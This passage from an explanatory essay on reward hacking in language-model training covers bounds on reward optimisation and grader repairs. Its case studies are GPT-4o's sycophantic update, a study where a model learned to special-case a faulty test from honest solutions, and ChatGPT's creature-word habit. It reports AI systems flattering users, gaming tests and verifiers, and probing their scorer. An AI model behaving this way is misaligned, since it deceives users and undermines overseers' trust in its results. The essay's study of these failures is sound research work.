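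*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing rewards that misjudge different answers. When a reward reversed the ranking of the best answers, performance looked acceptable at first and then collapsed. Training with a reward that ranked only the top 10 per cent of answers correctly soon came close to the best possible result. Performance therefore does not have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score makes a reward numerically wrong but harmless, because the ranking stays the same. It also cites work in which true quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

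### How far developers can optimise

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better true scores, but they didn't find a simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that the expected true gain can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of answers relevant to any one prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody has information about the quality of the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

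If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this ceiling on divergence by only 37 per cent. The ceiling should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond it, the policy moves further from its starting behaviour without any new information about what people want.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller ones on its judgements. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The trend held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model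 without training a new policy, and no people judged the answers.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with a small OpenAI model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from Anthropic also graded the model's answers on a separate medical test. The researchers didn't use the stronger judge for training because it cost 20 times as much.

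Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72 per cent. A constant bias in either judge could explain a gap between the scores, but not why they later moved in opposite directions. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, and these might change as the model's style changes.

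Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns reward every time. This slows overoptimisation but does not prevent it. In a science version of the experiment, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without the remedy, and 18.0 or 16.4 points with it.

### Repairing the grader

The best way to fix a faulty signal is to replace it with a more accurate one. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. Training on an exact reward raised its average score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871. When the reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision, the model learned to pad its list, and in one explanation it cited eight features when three were enough.

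Developers rarely have an exact reward. They can stop training early, but they need an independent measure of quality to know when. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record of training can't reveal which rewarded answers are wrong if the only information about correctness comes from the grader. A KL penalty doesn't replace an independent measure. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping and gave no better true score at the same distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

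Developers can also collect new judgements and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Developers can add a monitor to the reward too, but the blog post *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that the grader and the monitor together form a new reward, which is still imperfect and which the model can still exploit. A monitor kept out of training is more useful as an independent check.

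Capable agents may investigate their grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal,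 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward based on user ratings can lead training to strengthen flattery, even if the ratings are useful overall. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward, while the flattering reply scores 0.3 higher on user ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply earns more once w exceeds 0.4. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.45 therefore switches training from strengthening candour to strengthening flattery, although neither reward has changed.

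On this account, the model learned the behaviour that its combined reward favoured, but that reward no longer matched what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its post doesn't report an experiment that retrained the model without the ratings. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

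OpenAI's checks before release failed partly because they had a similar weakness. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. A test that measures whether users like a reply can't easily detect that the model has become too eager to please them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model.

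OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. On the night of 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Going back worked well because the fault was recent and OpenAI still had a model without it. To prevent a recurrence, OpenAI planned to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training, which matter more in the long run because the same mixture of rewards would presumably produce the same behaviour again.

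### Learning to cheat from correct answers

The agent that ignored the coin had learned an unintended rule from correct rewards. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) reports a more surprising case, in which a model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks after training only on honest solutions to tasks of the same kind.

Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks that each included several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case. They first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They then removed every solution that cheated and trained the model on the remaining 146 examples, without the instruction to cheat. The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original.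 When they kept the instruction in the training examples, it cheated less often than before.

The reasoning in the honest examples still came from a model that had been told to cheat. Half of these examples mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one of the tests was wrong. In some examples, the model considered a special case but then wrote the correct program. Training made all of this text more likely, including the reasoning, and taught the model to produce it without any instruction.

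Some invented numbers show how the cheating could increase. Suppose that, without the instruction, the model's reasoning mentions passing the tests in 10 per cent of solutions and the model cheats in half of those, or 5 per cent overall. With the instruction, its reasoning mentions the tests in 56 per cent of solutions and it again cheats in half of those, or 28 per cent overall. After the researchers remove the cheating solutions, 72 of every 100 remain, and 28 of those 72 (39 per cent) still mention the tests. If a model learns to reason this way without the instruction, its reasoning will mention the tests almost four times as often as before.

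Training also weakens the link between thinking about the tests and cheating, because none of the examples ends in a cheat. If the link stayed at 50 per cent, the model would cheat 19 per cent of the time. If the link fell below about 13 per cent, the model would cheat less than it did originally. The outcome depends on whether the increase in thinking about the tests outweighs the weakening of the link, and a model that already thinks about the tests very often has little room for an increase. This fits the results for other models trained on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, cheated less. All of them still cheated more than they did when the training examples included the instruction.

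The effect transferred to other models, so a hidden statistical pattern in GPT-4o-mini's outputs is less likely to be the only cause, though it may have contributed. Azarbal and colleagues had not yet tested this directly by removing the reasoning and training only on the programs. Grading errors are an unlikely explanation, because they checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three cheats that an AI judge had missed. The experiment covers only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

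Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions, with the instruction to cheat removed, produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on solutions that all cheated. A commenter calls this comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction. A model can learn from such examples to cheat only when asked, which is how inoculation prompting limits the spread of bad behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues did roughly the opposite by removing a request that had influenced the examples.

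Turner takes the result as support for his view that training reinforces the thinking that leads to a reward, not just the rewarded answer. The experiment supports this for reasoning the model writes down. As another commenter points out, it is weaker evidence about hidden computation, where Turner's correction to his 2022 essay still applies.

The final programs were already correct, so checking them more accurately wouldn't have helped. Developers could instead produce training examples under the instructions they plan to use in training, or select examples for their reasoning as well as their answers. But penalising suspicious reasoning might teach a model to cheat without writing about it.

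### Goblins outside the "Nerdy" personality

Several of these failures seem to have occurred one after another in the case of ChatGPT's creature metaphors. OpenAI first investigated in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that mentions of "gremlin" had risen by 52 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "goblin" had risen more. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

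The "Nerdy" personality accounted for two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin" but only 2.5 per cent of responses, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The personality's system prompt, which described a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension, explains some of the difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the replies with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

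OpenAI describes what followed as a feedback loop. The evidence is better for some steps than for others.

| Step | What OpenAI observed | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | It had designed a reward for this purpose | Nothing |
| Some of the rewarded replies contain creature words | The reward usually scored such replies higher | That the reward caused the habit to grow |
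| The words become more common in the model's replies | Mentions rose during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt | That the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other conversations |
| Developers reuse the model's replies as example answers | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data included many examples with these words | That they came from replies affected by the Nerdy reward |
| The next model uses the words more readily | GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality | That the example answers contributed to the increase |

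The best evidence of spread is that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If training raises a reply's log-odds by the same amount in every conversation, rare words become more common by about the same factor in each. For example, a rate of 1 per cent with the prompt and a rate of 0.01 per cent without it would both double. A change that depended on the prompt would have raised only the rate with it. However, another reward that favoured creature words in every conversation would produce the same pattern, and OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward to rule this out. It also doesn't explain why the model wrote about goblins before any reward could strengthen the habit.

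Within the Nerdy personality, the model was following a faulty reward, and the remedy was to remove that reward. Outside it, the reward didn't apply, so the Nerdy grader could not have discouraged creature words there. To keep the playful style in one personality only, developers would need to train the model on ordinary conversations in which creature words receive less reward. Experiments on insecure code have shown that contrasting examples can confine a behaviour to one condition. Inoculation prompting might also help, but it is less dependable. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a variant that reduced test rigging in two of three models but failed on two other kinds of task.

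OpenAI's case doesn't allow a controlled comparison, but researchers can set one up. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a training set in which every answer mentions goblins. A small Qwen model wrote the answers under a system prompt for a nerdy mentor. Researchers can train a model on such answers and measure how far the habit of mentioning goblins carries over to other prompts.

### Habits that no longer earn a reward

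OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The prompt that most often produced those words was gone, so the drop doesn't show that the model had unlearned anything. OpenAI's changes to the reward and the training data came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before the company found the cause. The return of goblin references in GPT-5.5 is therefore not a clean example of a habit outlasting its signal, because the model may have learned the habit from old example answers, or the faulty reward may still have been active during part of its training.

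Habits should generally outlast the reward for them, though. If developers stop rewarding creature words and later graders neither favour nor penalise them, the updates tend to cancel out, as they do for any stylistic feature unrelated to success, and the habit stays roughly where it was. If a new stage of training starts from a model that already mentions goblins, a KL penalty can even discourage the model from dropping the habit. To remove it, developers have to train against it or, as with GPT-4o, return to a model that never had it.

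Developers can also suppress a learned habit with an instruction. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told Codex never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction changes what users see but leaves the habit in the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

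When developers train new models on old models' answers, a habit can grow even if the new training doesn't reward it. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a model's replies mention goblins, and the people or programs selecting example answers slightly favour such replies, so that the odds of a mention are 1.5 times as high among the selected answers. If each new model reproduces the rate in its examples, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 over five generations, and the rate reaches about 0.75 per cent. If the selection were neutral, the rate would stay at about 0.1 per cent, so reusing a model's answers can preserve a habit, but the habit grows only if something also favours it.

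Correcting the reward does not change the answers that developers have already saved for training, so they also have to clean that data. A word search is enough to find mentions of goblins, although OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Other habits are much harder to filter out. In the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, every program in the training data was an honest solution, but the model still learned to cheat from the reasoning that came before each program.
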